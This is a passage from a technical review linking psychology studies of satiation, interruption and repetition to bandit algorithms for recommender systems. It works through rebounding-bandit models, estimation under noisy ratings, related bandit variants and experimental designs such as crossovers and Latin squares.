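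People who heard the mix enjoyed the session more than those who heard only their favourite when there were no gaps, but less when there were one-minute gaps. Both differences were large, each accounting for about a fifth of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained.

The ratings after each play show the same pattern. The average slope was −3.00 per play among people who heard one song back to back, and −0.58, too small to distinguish from zero, among those who had gaps between plays. These slopes are probably in points on the 101-point rating scale. Galak and colleagues call them standardised, but a standardised slope with a single predictor can't go below −1. If they are in points, the favourite song's rating fell by about 24 points over nine plays without gaps and about 5 with them. Tiredness is an unlikely explanation, because people who heard the mix back to back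 sat through just as many plays and did not show the same drop.

This evidence is limited. The steep decline comes from only 20 people. The mix also repeated songs, about three times each, so the experiment compares more repetition with less. People enjoyed the sessions with gaps less overall, perhaps because they disliked waiting. A feed would normally fill the gap with something else, and the gap's effect would depend on what that was.

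People misjudge how much variety they need when there are gaps between items. In a second experiment, 70 students made playlists of ten plays from nine classical pieces. With two-minute gaps, students who planned the whole list in advance included more different pieces than students who chose one at a time, and they enjoyed the music less. Without gaps, these differences did not appear. A third experiment, with 138 students and photographs, varied the gap from 0 to 90 seconds. The tendency to plan too much variety was clear only at 90 seconds, and at 30 seconds the p-value was 0.14.

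In *Enjoy It Again*, O'Brien (2019) found a similar error in seven studies with 3,356 people. Many people who repeated a museum visit, a film or a video game found it less dull than others had predicted. Users who can set the amount of variety in a recommender's menu may ask for more than they would enjoy.

Recovery may also depend on whether people feel free to choose. Si, Hu and Dai (2025, *Lack of Autonomy and Spontaneous Recovery from Hedonic Decline*) report four laboratory studies in which people recovered more slowly when their choices were constrained. How long a service should wait before repeating a song might therefore depend on whether the listener selected it or it came on through autoplay, but this would have to be tested on a real service.

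### Do interruptions help?

*Interrupted Consumption*, a 2008 paper by Nelson and Meyvis, reports six studies in which breaks made pleasant experiences, such as listening to songs or sitting in a massage chair, more enjoyable. People nevertheless avoided the breaks when they could choose.

Nelson, Meyvis and Galak (2009) extended the idea to video in *Enhancing the Television-Viewing Experience through Commercial Interruptions*. They expected viewers' response to a programme to recover while it was absent, and expected that something new in between could also refresh the response. Their six studies compared continuous and interrupted viewing.

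| What people watched | People | Interrupted | Continuous | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sitcom | 87 | 0.92 | −0.90 | −5 to 5, against another sitcom |
| Cartoon sword fight | 102 | 5.38 | 4.47 | 1 to 7, against another clip |
| Duck documentary | 140 | 4.13 | 3.54 | 1 to 9 |
| Bison and desert documentaries | about 130 | 5.20 | 4.62 | 1 to 9 |
| Sword fight, viewers up to 35 | part of 107 | 6.2 | 5.2 | 1 to 9 |
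| Sword fight, viewers over 35 | part of 107 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 1 to 9 |
| Dance video that wears out quickly | part of 98 | 5.35 | 3.41 | 1 to 9 |
| Dance video that hardly wears out | part of 98 | 5.15 | 5.38 | 1 to 9 |

The experiment with documentaries about bison and deserts is the most similar to the comics experiment. Participants watched both films without advertisements. One group watched one film after the other, while the second group alternated, watching the first half of each film and then the second half of each. The first group rated the second half of the session 0.8 points lower than the first half, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. The group that alternated rated the two halves about equally.

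In a pretest, viewers' enjoyment of one of the two dance videos from Bollywood films fell quickly, while their enjoyment of the other hardly fell. Interruptions made only the first more enjoyable, as one would expect if breaks work by reversing a decline in enjoyment.

But the main result has not held up. Several of the p-values in the original studies lie between 0.03 and 0.05, where a chance finding is a real possibility. FORRT's *Enhancing the Television-Viewing Experience through Commercial Interruptions*, an entry in an atlas of replications, reports that Leahy and colleagues repeated one of the tests in 2019. They found no difference between the conditions in a sample of 380 people, and a significant difference in the opposite direction in a sample of 1,125. The larger sample deserves more weight than the original because it was about eight times the size of the group that watched the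 duck documentary. These results don't refute every claim about rest, but the evidence doesn't justify designing a feed on the assumption that interruptions improve it.

Alternating between types of stimuli may even be worse than grouping them by type. In *Better Together*, Chen and Redden (2024) report six studies in which enjoyment fell more slowly when stimuli were grouped than when the types were mixed. They attribute this to people noticing more details when they stay with one type. Grouping had no advantage when regular distractions separated the stimuli or when the stimuli had little detail to notice.

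This could help explain why heavy comic readers preferred blocks, if daily readers notice more in a series than occasional readers do. However, Liu and colleagues asked for a rating and an attention check after every comic. If those count as regular distractions, Chen and Redden's results predict no advantage for blocks.

### From one repeated song to a feed of new songs

Most of these experiments exposed people to the same item repeatedly, while a feed usually offers new items of a similar kind. A person might tire of hearing the same joke but still enjoy new ones.

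Some decline carries over to new material. Viewers of the continuous version of the duck documentary enjoyed the second half less, by about half a point, even though every minute was new. Kim notes that enjoyment tends to fall over a museum visit, although the visitor keeps seeing different works. He treats playlists and social media feeds as the same type of experience, made up of separate units. In his experiments, which held the total amount constant, enjoyment lasted longer when successive units got smaller, as when a post with three photos comes before a post with one.

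However, liking should decline more slowly in a feed than with a single repeated song, because new items add new details. The dance videos show that liking may not decline at all if the material is varied enough. The effect sizes Curmei and colleagues collected are therefore a poor guide to how fast people tire of a genre.

It is less certain how the mere-exposure effect would carry over. A new comic in a familiar series shares its characters, drawing style and sense of humour with earlier ones. If familiarity with those features raises liking, the gain should be largest for people who are new to the series and small for regular readers. This alone would favour blocks for light readers. Liu and colleagues found the reverse, so tedium would have to outweigh familiarity for those readers within ten comics. Some psychologists also think that repeated items become more likeable because they stand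 out from the others on show. If so, repetition may raise liking less in a feed that consists almost entirely of one genre, because nothing in that genre would stand out.

Spacing plausibly affects liking for a genre too, but the gaps in these experiments lasted from 30 seconds to two minutes, so we can infer little from them about how much a listener recovers overnight or over a week. Attention probably matters more for music than for comics, since people often play music in the background and can't read a comic that way. Someone who listens closely to a playlist could tire of it quickly, while someone who plays it while cooking could come to like it more.

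The designer of an algorithm also has to decide what counts as a repeat. Redden (2008), cited by Nelson and colleagues, found that people tired less when repeated experiences were divided into subcategories. Similarly, *Multi-experience framing*, accepted by the Journal of Consumer Research in 2026, shows that people enjoy an experience more when they perceive it as several things at once. A listener who thinks of ten tracks as "jazz" may tire of them sooner than one who thinks of the same tracks as bebop, swing and fusion. A bandit arm that pools all jazz would give both listeners the same exposure count, even if one perceived far more repetition.

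## Rebounding bandits: liking that wears out and recovers

In the laboratory, enjoyment often fell with repetition and sometimes came back after a break. Liu and colleagues built both effects into a bandit problem they call rebounding bandits. Their 2021 paper, published two years before the comics experiment by the same first author, contains no new data from people. It draws on the psychology of satiation and on early marketing studies, which found that price, design and promotion did not fully explain why shoppers kept switching brands.

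### A running score for satiation

Each arm has a satiation score s, which stays at zero until the first pull. Let u be 1 if the algorithm pulls the arm in the current round and 0 if it doesn't. The score in the next round is

next s = γ × (s + u) + noise,

and a pull earns

reward = b − λ × s.

Here b is the base reward, which the person gets from the arm when it is completely fresh. The factor λ ≥ 0 sets how much satiation lowers the reward. The retention factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of satiation that carries over from one round to the next. The noise covers incidental reasons for being more or less tired of something.

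Suppose b is 7, λ is 1, γ is 0.5 and there is no noise. Consecutive pulls give rewards of 7, 6.5, 6.25 and 6.125, approaching 6, with each drop half the one before. If the algorithm then stops pulling the arm, satiation halves every round. With γ at 0.8, satiation could approach 4 instead of 1, and it would take about three rounds of rest to halve.

The model counts time in rounds, so an hour's break between two rounds has no effect. Liu and colleagues mention that a designer could represent breaks by adding an arm that shows nothing. Each arm also has its own score, so in the model a diner who is sick of one pizzeria is no less willing to go to another.

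The comics experiment gives a rough idea of plausible values for λ and γ. With γ at 0.5, the model predicts that ratings of a series will be about 0.77 × λ higher in the CYCLE order than in REPEAT. The gap of 0.94 among light readers would imply a λ of about 1.2. With γ at 0.8, the same gap would imply a λ of only about 0.5, so one gap cannot determine both values. Heavy readers preferred REPEAT by 0.59 points, which would require a negative λ, and the model does not allow that.

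### Saving the better arm for the last round

A greedy policy always pulls the arm that is worth most right now. Liu and colleagues give an example in which this is a mistake, even though the algorithm knows everything about the arms. The example has four rounds, with γ at 0.5 and λ at 1. Arm A has a base reward of 5 and arm B has 5.875.

| Round | Greedy choice | Reward | Better choice | Reward |
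|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 5.875 | B | 5.875 |
| 2 | B | 5.375 | B | 5.375 |
| 3 | B | 5.125 | A | 5.000 |
| 4 | A or B | 5.000 | B | 5.500 |
| Total | | 21.375 | | 21.750 |

Switching to A in the third round lowers that round's reward by 0.125. But it rests B, which then earns 0.5 more in the last round than either arm would have under the greedy policy. The net gain is 0.375, and no other order does better. For a session of T rounds, Liu and colleagues set B's lead over A so that the two arms tie in the last round of the greedy policy. The same switch then gains γ − γ^(T−1).

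Without noise, the total reward is the sum of the base rewards minus a penalty for every pair of pulls of the same arm. The penalty for two pulls d rounds apart is λ × γ^d, which shrinks as d grows. If the greedy policy takes A in the last round, both orders contain three pulls of B and one of A. In the greedy order, the pairs of B pulls are 1, 1 and 2 rounds apart, with penalties of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. In the better order, they are 1, 2 and 3 rounds apart, with penalties of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125.

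### Why cycling suits identical arms

If all arms have the same b, λ and γ, the base rewards add up to the same total in any order, so the best order is the one with the smallest total satiation penalty. Cycling through the arms minimizes the penalty because it keeps repeats of the same arm as far apart as possible. With two identical arms, six rounds, γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, alternating loses 1.125 points to satiation. Showing one arm three times and then the other three times loses 2.5, and showing the same arm six times loses just over 4.

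Liu and colleagues prove the general result by swapping pulls. If an order ever passes over the freshest arm, there is a last round in which it does so, and the arm pulled in the next round must have been fresher than the one pulled in that round. Swapping those two pulls, and where necessary swapping the two arms in later rounds as well, always raises the total. An order that can't be improved this way must pull the freshest arm every time, which means cycling through the arms.

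The greedy policy therefore finds the best order when arms are identical. It doesn't require the values of γ, λ or b, since the arm that has gone unplayed longest is always the one the user is least tired of. But genres are rarely identical. Someone may like comedy more than drama and also tire of it faster.

With unequal arms, the algorithm must weigh an arm's higher base reward against the benefit of letting it rest, and the right choice depends on the whole history of pulls. Five arms and thirty rounds allow about 9 × 10²⁰ orders. A commercial optimiser took 1,610 seconds to find the best order for one such problem. On a problem with a hundred rounds, Liu and colleagues stopped it after 24 hours, when it had found an order worth 491.3 points but had not ruled out one worth as much as 555.3.

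In practice, the algorithm plans only w rounds at a time. It finds the best order for the next w rounds, carries it out, and then plans the next w. When w is 1, this is the greedy policy. In the thirty-round problem, the algorithm took less than two seconds for every w from 1 to 15 and earned a total similar to the optimum.

The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than this performance. For the hundred-round problem and a window of ten, the bound on the loss is about 600 points, more than the best order could earn. The method also ignores rounds beyond each window, so nothing in it keeps a favourite arm fresh for the next window. Replanning after every round might help, but Liu and colleagues leave that for later work because it takes more computing.

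### Explore-Estimate-Plan

So far the algorithm has known γ, λ and b. When it doesn't, Liu and colleagues propose an algorithm called Explore-Estimate-Plan.

The algorithm first pulls each arm many times in a row, one arm after another, for about T^(2/3) rounds in total. With T = 1,000 and five arms, that is about 100 rounds, or 20 per arm. The first reward from each arm shows its base reward, because there is no satiation yet. Subtracting each later reward from the first gives a shortfall x, which equals λ × s.

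The algorithm then estimates γ and λ from how the shortfall grows. For consecutive pulls,

next x = γ × x + λγ + noise.

This is a straight line with slope γ and intercept λγ, so ordinary least squares can fit it. For example, if the shortfalls are 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.75, each one after the first is 1 plus half the previous one. The slope γ is therefore 0.5, and dividing the intercept of 1 by the slope gives a λ of 2. The algorithm then uses these estimates to plan w rounds at a time until the session ends.

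A single straight line is possible only because the gaps between pulls are equal. If the gap varies, so does the slope, because satiation has had more or less time to fade. The algorithm therefore finishes exploring before it starts to plan. Liu and colleagues show that other exploration orders with regular gaps, such as cycling through the arms, have the same regret guarantee.

Regret grows at most on the order of √K × T^(2/3) × log T. The exponent 2/3 comes from balancing two sources of regret. Exploring for n rounds adds regret proportional to n. The estimates then have errors of order 1/√n, which add regret of about T/√n over the rest of the session. The two amounts are equal when n is about T^(2/3).

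The benchmark for this regret is the best plan for each block of w rounds, starting from the person's state at the start of the block. An algorithm that has already bored the person is compared with a plan for an equally bored person, so most of the harm from its earlier choices doesn't count. Setting w to T would count all of it, but would require solving the planning problem that took the optimiser more than a day.

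Exploration also shows the arms in blocks, as REPEAT did, which is unpleasant for anyone who dislikes repetition. For a session of fifty comics from five series, T^(2/3) is about 14, so exploration shows roughly three comics per series. Three ratings give only two points for fitting the line, which is too few to average out noise.

Liu and colleagues tested the method by having it choose among five arms for simulated people. Base rewards ranged from 2 to 10, γ from 0.5 to 0.8 and λ from 1 to 3. The errors in the estimates of γ and λ shrank in proportion to 1/√n, as the theory predicts. For sessions of 60 to 400 rounds and windows of 2, 5, 8 and 10, regret grew at close to the predicted rate of T^(2/3). But the simulated people satiated exactly as the model assumes, so these results confirm the mathematics but don't show whether real people satiate this way. The simulations also don't compare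 the method with a standard algorithm such as the upper-confidence-bound rule.

### What noisy ratings do to the estimate

The noise in this model affects only satiation. Given the satiation score, the reward is exact, as if people always reported their enjoyment perfectly, whereas real ratings also vary from one occasion to the next. The planning results would still hold with noisy rewards because they concern average rewards, but the learning method depends on the rewards being exact.

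Suppose each rating also contains an independent error. A rating that is too low by chance makes the current shortfall look large, but the next shortfall doesn't inherit the error. High values of x therefore tend to be followed by lower ones for reasons unrelated to recovery, and the fitted line becomes too flat. Over a long run of repeats, the estimated slope approaches

γ × V / (V + E),

where V is the variance of the true shortfall and E is the variance of the rating error. If the two are equal, the estimate of γ is half the true value.

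For an arm with a γ of 0.8 and a λ of 2, the algorithm will estimate γ at 0.4 and λ at 12 if V equals E and the first rating happens to be accurate. These estimates correctly predict that endless repetition lowers the reward to 8 points below the base, but nearly all their other predictions are wrong. They predict that a single pull lowers the next reward by 4.8 points, when the real drop is 1.6. They also predict that three rounds of rest after a long run bring the reward back to about 0.5 points below the base, when it would still be 4.1 points below, so the algorithm would bring the favourite back too soon.

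More exploration doesn't solve this and can make it worse. Early in a run of repeats, the shortfall rises quickly, which makes γ fairly easy to estimate. Later it levels off, and the remaining movement is mostly noise. An error in the first rating causes a separate problem because the algorithm uses that rating as the base reward. If someone rates their first comic a point too high, the algorithm will overestimate the series by a point whenever it is fresh.

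### Noisy responses with known dynamics

*Non-Stationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (Mintz, Aswani and colleagues, 2017) had already allowed for noisy rewards. In its model, each arm has a hidden state that moves in one direction when the algorithm pulls the arm and can drift back when it doesn't. The arm's average reward depends on this state and on a fixed quality of the arm. With suitable settings, the state is the satiation score of a rebounding bandit, but the model can also describe arms that become more effective with use.

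The algorithm estimates each arm's fixed quality and starting state by maximum likelihood, then adds a bonus for uncertainty, like other upper-confidence-bound rules. However, it requires the state's dynamics in advance, including the recovery rate. Mintz and colleagues assume known dynamics and noisy responses, whereas in rebounding bandits the dynamics are unknown and the responses are exact. A music service would usually face both unknown dynamics and noisy responses.

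Regret in their model can grow as slowly as log T, much slower than T^(2/3), but Liu and colleagues class it as instantaneous regret, which compares each choice with the best arm at that moment. In the four-round example, the greedy policy has no instantaneous regret but still earns 0.375 less than it could.

The human evidence comes from health messages and advertising. Mintz and colleagues cite research suggesting that internet users become habituated to standardised ads. They also used data from a trial on physical activity and weight loss to simulate how people respond to motivational messages. Their algorithm increased simulated participants' walking by roughly 1,000 steps a day compared with other algorithms, but it did not choose messages for any real participants.

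When an algorithm personalises messages, it may quickly settle on the best one for each person and rarely send the others, so researchers may have too little data to tell whether those others work. *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics*, the 2025 paper that simulates a workplace trial of prompts to sit less, adapts Thompson sampling to habituation and recovery, with regret of order T^(3/4). It then sets a minimum probability for every arm in every round, so that the algorithm keeps collecting data on all the messages.

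Part of the required minimum shrinks as the number of people grows. The other part is (1 + A) / ((1 − A)T), where T is the number of rounds and A, between 0 and 1, is the share of the hidden state that lasts from one round to the next. With 210 rounds, this part is about 1.4% if A is 0.5 and about 9% if A is 0.9. When the state fades slowly, a person's initial mood is hard to distinguish from a lasting effect of the message, so the algorithm has to explore more.

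In one simulation with 15 participants and three arms, the versions with a minimum probability had more than a 90% chance of detecting a real difference between two arms, while the versions without one did not. Choosing arms at random gave the most statistical power but also the highest regret. The simulation based on the workplace trial had a similar result. A recommender's owner would face the same trade-off if they wanted to know whether a neglected genre had recovered.

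### Counting pulls or counting rest

Other bandit models differ mainly in what they remember about past pulls.

| Model | What the reward depends on | What rest does |
|---|---|---|
| Rotting | Total number of pulls | Nothing |
| Recharging | Rounds since the last pull | Restores the reward |
| Blocking | Whether a fixed waiting time has passed | Makes the arm available again |
| Rebounding | All past pulls, with older ones counting less | Restores the reward gradually |
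| Habituation and recovery | A hidden state with known dynamics | Moves the state back |
| Weighted tallying | A weighted count of recent pulls | Removes old pulls from the count |

*Rotting Bandits* (Levine, Crammer and Mannor, 2017) assumes that an arm's average reward never rises and depends only on how often the algorithm has pulled it. If the average rewards are known, the greedy policy is optimal. Each arm's rewards come in descending order, so always taking the highest one available collects the T largest rewards in T pulls. Resting an arm gains nothing because its average reward changes only when it is pulled.

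When rewards are unknown and noisy, Levine and colleagues average only the most recent pulls of each arm and choose the arm with the highest average. The regret of this method grows on the order of T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones* (2018) later improved on this rate. But the greedy policy loses its guarantee in the mixed problems that Seznec and colleagues study, where one arm declines with use and another with time.

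Levine and colleagues cite evidence from people that click rates fall as articles get more exposure, and that crowdworkers get bored transcribing licence plates. Neither finding shows that the decline is permanent. The click rates could also have fallen because the news was getting old or because the keenest readers clicked first.

In recharging bandits, which Kleinberg and Immorlica introduced in 2018, an arm's reward depends only on the number of rounds since its last pull. In *Non-Stationary Bandits under Recharging Payoffs* (2022), the reward rises with that number and stops rising after some finite delay. One play of a song followed by three rounds of rest therefore has the same effect as ten plays followed by the same rest. In a rebounding bandit with γ = 0.8 and no noise, ten plays would leave more than four times as much satiation as one.

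The greedy policy's performance depends on how an arm's reward recovers with rest. *A Last Switch Dependent Analysis of Satiation and Seasonality in Bandits* (2021) reports that the policy gets at least half of the optimal total reward if each extra round of rest adds less than the one before. The same paper gives an example outside this case. One arm gives a reward of 1 after a rest but only, say, 0.01 immediately after a pull, and the other arm always gives 0. The greedy policy keeps pulling the first arm and gets a total of 1.99 over a hundred rounds, while alternating between the two arms gets 50.

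According to *Last Switch Dependent Bandits with Monotone Payoff Functions* (2023), Immorlica and Kleinberg found a better planner for rewards with this kind of diminishing recovery. Given enough computing time, it can get arbitrarily close to the optimum. *Recovering Bandits* (2019) notes that always playing the single best arm is a poor benchmark here too.

*Blocking Bandits* (Basu, Sen and colleagues, 2019) replaces gradual recovery with a rule that makes an arm unavailable for a fixed number of rounds after each pull, then returns it at full value. *Offline Planning and Online Learning under Recovering Rewards* (2021) treats this model as a special case of rewards that rise with rest. Basu and colleagues show that the time needed to compute the best schedule must grow very fast with the number of arms, unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false. However, pulling the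 best available arm each round is guaranteed to earn about 63% of the optimum in the long run.

Basu and colleagues motivate the ban with the example of recommending the same product too often. A ban is easy to add to a recommender, but it is a crude model of the gradual, varied declines in liking that psychologists measured in the laboratory.

### When repetition is supposed to win

All these models of recovery favour some variety. Malik, Igoe and colleagues (2023) give the opposite advice in *Weighted Tallying Bandits*, though they model memory in a very similar way. An arm's loss, meaning how badly a pull turns out, depends on a weighted count of its pulls in the last m rounds. The weights can differ between rounds, whereas earlier tallying bandits weighted all m rounds equally. A rebounding bandit's satiation score is also such a count if we remove its noise and cut it off after m rounds.

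Without further assumptions, learning in this model is infeasible. Malik and colleagues construct a case in which an arm gives a reward only after one unknown pattern of choices in the previous m − 1 rounds. If m is 21, there are about a million patterns to try. To rule out such cases, they assume repeated exposure optimality, which means that some arm, after m pulls in a row, does at least as well as any arm after any other recent history.

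The best policy is then to find that arm and repeat it. Malik and colleagues' algorithm plays each candidate arm many times in a row, ignores the first half of the results and averages the second half. It drops the arms that are clearly worse, then repeats the process with longer runs. Regret grows roughly as √(KT), plus some extra regret from the runs, even when measured against the best possible sequence of arms.

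The algorithm needs an upper limit on m, and Malik and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do well without one. An arm might look bad for the first 99 consecutive pulls and become the best on the hundredth, and an algorithm would have to pull it a hundred times in a row to find out.

Repeated exposure optimality and satiation can both hold only if some arm never wears out and its reward is at least as high as every other arm's when fresh. Otherwise, an algorithm built on the wrong assumption can lose a lot of reward. Suppose one arm has a base reward of 10, a λ of 2 and a γ of 0.8, while another always gives a reward of 3. After many plays in a row, the first arm's reward falls to 2, so the elimination algorithm would eventually drop it and get 3 per round. Alternating between the two arms would average about 4.7 per round.

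Rotating among options can also be a mistake, because some get better with immediate repetition. Malik and colleagues cite a study of professional darts players whose first throw was less accurate than the throws right after it. Even the few seconds needed to fetch the darts could undo the improvement. In a simulation based on the study's figures, players miss about 70% of first throws and 60% of later ones, so an algorithm that switched players after every throw would get only the less accurate first throws.

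Their other examples are basketball free throws, which improved over at least three consecutive shots, and Formula One lap times, which tend to fall during a race partly because the car burns fuel and gets lighter. All this evidence concerns performance rather than enjoyment. For recommender systems, Malik and colleagues say only that someone may plausibly need to see a type of content several times before knowing whether they like it. They leave testing this on recommender data to future work.

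Mere-exposure experiments would have been more relevant evidence, since they measured liking and often found that it rose. *Best Arm Identification for Stochastic Rising Bandits* (2023) studies a simple version of this growth, in which an arm's reward never falls and each pull adds no more than the one before. But the gain doesn't fade when the arm goes unused, and the task is to find the arm that will be best at the end of a fixed number of rounds.

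None of these assumptions covers a person who first warms to something and then tires of it. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't handle fatigue after the initial improvement. Liu and colleagues list growing brand loyalty as a subject for future work. If someone's liking for a new genre followed this pattern, a recommender using a satiation model would stop suggesting the genre before they had learned to like it, and one using a model of repeated exposure would keep suggesting it after they got bored.

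## What fixed, repeated and random sequences can identify

A satiation model and a model of repeated exposure can lead to opposite recommendations for the same person, so a designer needs data that show which one fits. Some explanations predict exactly the same ratings for a given order of items, so adding participants who see that order can't distinguish them. A design identifies a quantity if it could reveal that quantity with unlimited data.

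### What four explanations predict

Suppose a cyclic order and a blocked order, like CYCLE and REPEAT, each have ten items per arm and go through arms 1 to 5 in the same order. An arm's gap is again its average rating in the cyclic order minus its average rating in the blocked order.

Suppose people simply get tired, so that each item lowers the rating of whatever comes next by δ. In the cyclic order, arm k comes up in places k, k + 5 and so on up to k + 45, which average k + 22.5. In the blocked order, its places average 10k − 4.5. The gap is therefore

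δ × [(10k − 4.5) − (k + 22.5)] = 9δ(k − 3).

Arm 1 does worse by 18δ in the cyclic order than in the blocked order, which puts all of arm 1's items at the start, when people are fresh. Arm 5 does better by 18δ in the cyclic order, and arm 3 does equally well in both. The five gaps add up to zero, as they would for any effect that depends only on an item's place in the session, because both orders fill the same fifty places.

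Satiation instead makes every gap positive and equal if all five arms have the same retention factor γ and strength λ in the rebounding-bandit model, because repeats are five rounds apart in the cyclic order and one round apart in the blocked order. But a chance difference between the groups can also produce five equal gaps, for example if the people in the cyclic order happen to rate every arm more generously.

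If liking changes only with the number of earlier pulls from an arm, as in rotting bandits, the two averages are equal, even if liking has halved by the tenth item. In either order, the tenth item from an arm comes after nine others from that arm.

| Explanation | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 | Arm 4 | Arm 5 | Average gap, first item of each arm | Average gap, tenth item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
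| Tiredness, δ = 0.01 | −0.18 | −0.09 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| Equal satiation, γ = 0.5, λ = 0.385 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.37 |
| More generous cyclic group | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Number of pulls alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns show the gap between the two orders for the same item, averaged over the arms, so differences in quality between items cancel out. Satiation makes this gap grow, a generous group keeps it constant, and tiredness turns it from positive to negative. Tiredness reverses the gap because the cyclic order puts the first items in places 1 to 5 and the tenth items in places 46 to 50, while the blocked order spreads both across the session.

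For the comics, the predicted gaps depend on the order of the series. In the orders given earlier, REPEAT began with the gag series and then the family series, while CYCLE began with family and then gag. Tiredness then predicts gaps of −19δ for gag, −8δ for family, 0 for conservative, 9δ for office and 18δ for liberal. Fitting a constant plus these terms to the five observed gaps gives a constant of 0.30 and a δ of about 0.007, or a third of a point over the whole session. Liu and colleagues number the arms the same way in both sequences, and assuming that each number refers to the same series in both gives almost the same δ.

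The fit is poor, since it predicts a gap of 0.36 for the office series, where the observed gap was 0.05. Tiredness may have added to the large gap for the liberal cartoons, but it can't explain why the gaps average 0.30 instead of zero. Giving each series its own λ would fit all five gaps perfectly, but it wouldn't test the satiation model, because five free parameters can fit any five gaps.

The trends within each series are more informative. The light readers' gap widened in four of the five series, which fits satiation but not steady tiredness. The heavy readers' gap was steadier, as we would expect from a chance difference between two small groups.

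If both orders start with the same item, ratings of that item can serve as a check on the groups. Nobody has any history yet, so any gap between the groups must come from chance. The comics data may not allow this check, because CYCLE seems to have started with a family comic and REPEAT with a gag. The check would also be weak with 78 people, because a single rating from each gives a standard error of about 0.41, too large to reveal a chance difference of 0.30.

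A better safeguard is to have everyone rate the same ten comics in the same order before the groups diverge, and then adjust for those ratings. Based on the variances estimated earlier from the comics data, this would cut the standard error of the average gap from about 0.25 to about 0.11, if people who rate generously at first continue to do so.

### Two satiation rates, one gap

Even if satiation were the only cause, one average gap could not determine both γ and λ, as the light readers' ratings showed. In the cyclic order, an arm's earlier pulls lie 5, 10, 15 and more rounds back, and in the blocked order 1, 2, 3 and more. Adding up the remaining satiation over ten pulls gives

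gap = λ × [9(γ − γ⁵) + 8(γ² − γ¹⁰) + … + 1(γ⁹ − γ⁴⁵)] / 10.

The comics gaps average 0.297, which fits either a γ of 0.5 with a λ of about 0.385 or a γ of 0.8 with a λ of about 0.165. The choice matters for an algorithm because after three rounds of rest, a person keeps an eighth of their satiation if γ is 0.5 and about half if γ is 0.8.

Rating curves can separate the two pairs, because the gap grows at different speeds.

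| Item from the arm | Gap if γ = 0.5, λ = 0.385 | Gap if γ = 0.8, λ = 0.165 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Third | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Fifth | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Tenth | 0.37 | 0.49 |

The gap grows by 0.19 between the second and tenth items in one case and by 0.41 in the other. With about 40 people in each order, the standard error of that growth would be around 0.2, so the comics experiment was too small to distinguish the two cases using these two items.

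Varying the gaps between repeats identifies γ more directly. The model predicts that d rounds after a single pull, the arm's rating is λγ^d below its fresh value. Dividing the drop after two rounds by the drop after one gives γ, and dividing the drop after one round by γ gives λ. With the first pair above, the drop is 0.19 after one round and 0.01 after five. With the second, it is 0.13 and 0.05.

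Telling such small drops apart takes a lot of data, because two ratings by the same person vary widely by chance. It would take about 4,600 pairs of ratings for the difference between drops of 0.19 and 0.13 to reach two standard errors. If the effect is three times as large, as it seemed to be among light readers, about 460 pairs would be enough.

Unequal gaps also complicate estimation, because the straight-line fit in Explore-Estimate-Plan needs equal gaps. For irregular sequences, Liu and colleagues suggest maximum likelihood, which searches for the parameter values that make the observed ratings most probable, but they give no guarantee of how much data it would need.

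### Comparing people with themselves

Much of the noise in the comics experiment came from differences between people. A crossover design removes most of it by giving everyone both conditions. Half of the participants might read 25 comics in rotation and then 25 in blocks, while the others start with the blocks. Subtracting each person's second average rating from their first cancels out how generously they rate. Half the gap between the two groups' averages of these differences gives the effect of rotation, because any general change between the first 25 comics and the second 25 affects both groups equally.

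Assuming the same variances as before, a crossover with 78 people would have a standard error of about 0.1, even if individuals' responses to rotation differed as much as those of heavy and light readers appeared to. The comics experiment would have needed several times as many people to be that precise.

The weakness of a crossover is that the first half can affect ratings in the second, which is a particular problem when such carryover is what the study is trying to measure. Suppose the blocks leave people bored enough to lower their later ratings by 0.2, and rotation does not. The people who start with blocks then rate the rotation 0.2 too low, so the estimated advantage of rotation, averaged over both orders, is 0.1 too small. A break between the halves helps if people recover during it, but recovery time is one of the things the researcher wants to find out. Splitting the session also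 leaves only five comics per series in each half, so satiation has less time to build up.

### Balancing what comes before each item

Fixed sequences also make it hard to separate how much people like an item from the effect of the item before it. In CYCLE, a liberal cartoon always follows an office comic. If office comics make politics look livelier by contrast, the liberal cartoons will get higher ratings, but the researcher won't be able to tell that the contrast is the cause. Blocks are hardly better, because nine of the ten items in each block follow an item from the same series.

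A Latin square solves part of the problem. It is a set of orders in which every arm appears once in every place. In a carryover-balanced version, every arm also follows every other arm equally often. Five arms, A to E, need ten orders:

ABECD, BCADE, CDBEA, DECAB, EADBC, and the same five read backwards.

A follows B twice, C twice, D twice and E twice, and the same holds for every other arm. If equal numbers of people get each order, the researcher can fit

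rating = person + place + arm + effect of the previous arm + noise,

and estimate the last effect separately from liking for the arm itself. Each arm appears twice in each of the five places, so tiredness falls equally on all of them.

These orders never repeat an arm immediately, so they can't show how satiation works from one round to the next. A longer sequence can include immediate repeats. Five arms make 25 ordered pairs if an arm can follow itself, and a sequence of 51 items, about the length of the comics session, can contain each pair exactly twice.

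Balancing pairs still controls only for the item immediately before. If γ is 0.8, a third of the satiation from one pull remains after five rounds, and an analysis based on this design would attribute some of it to the wrong arm. Balancing longer histories quickly becomes impractical, since five arms allow 3,125 different sequences of five pulls.

### Letting chance set the order

A random sequence produces a wide range of histories, though it doesn't balance them exactly. If each of five series has a one-in-five chance in every round, about ten of the 49 transitions in a session are immediate repeats. About a third of the time, a series returns more than five rounds after it last appeared. Because chance sets these gaps, a researcher can compare ratings after short and long rests without worrying that people rested from a series because they disliked it.

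The order of items within each series needs randomising too. On the comics platform, the seventh pull of a series always shows the same comic, so an effect of having seen the six earlier ones couldn't be separated from the quality of that comic. Shuffling each series separately for every reader would remove the problem.

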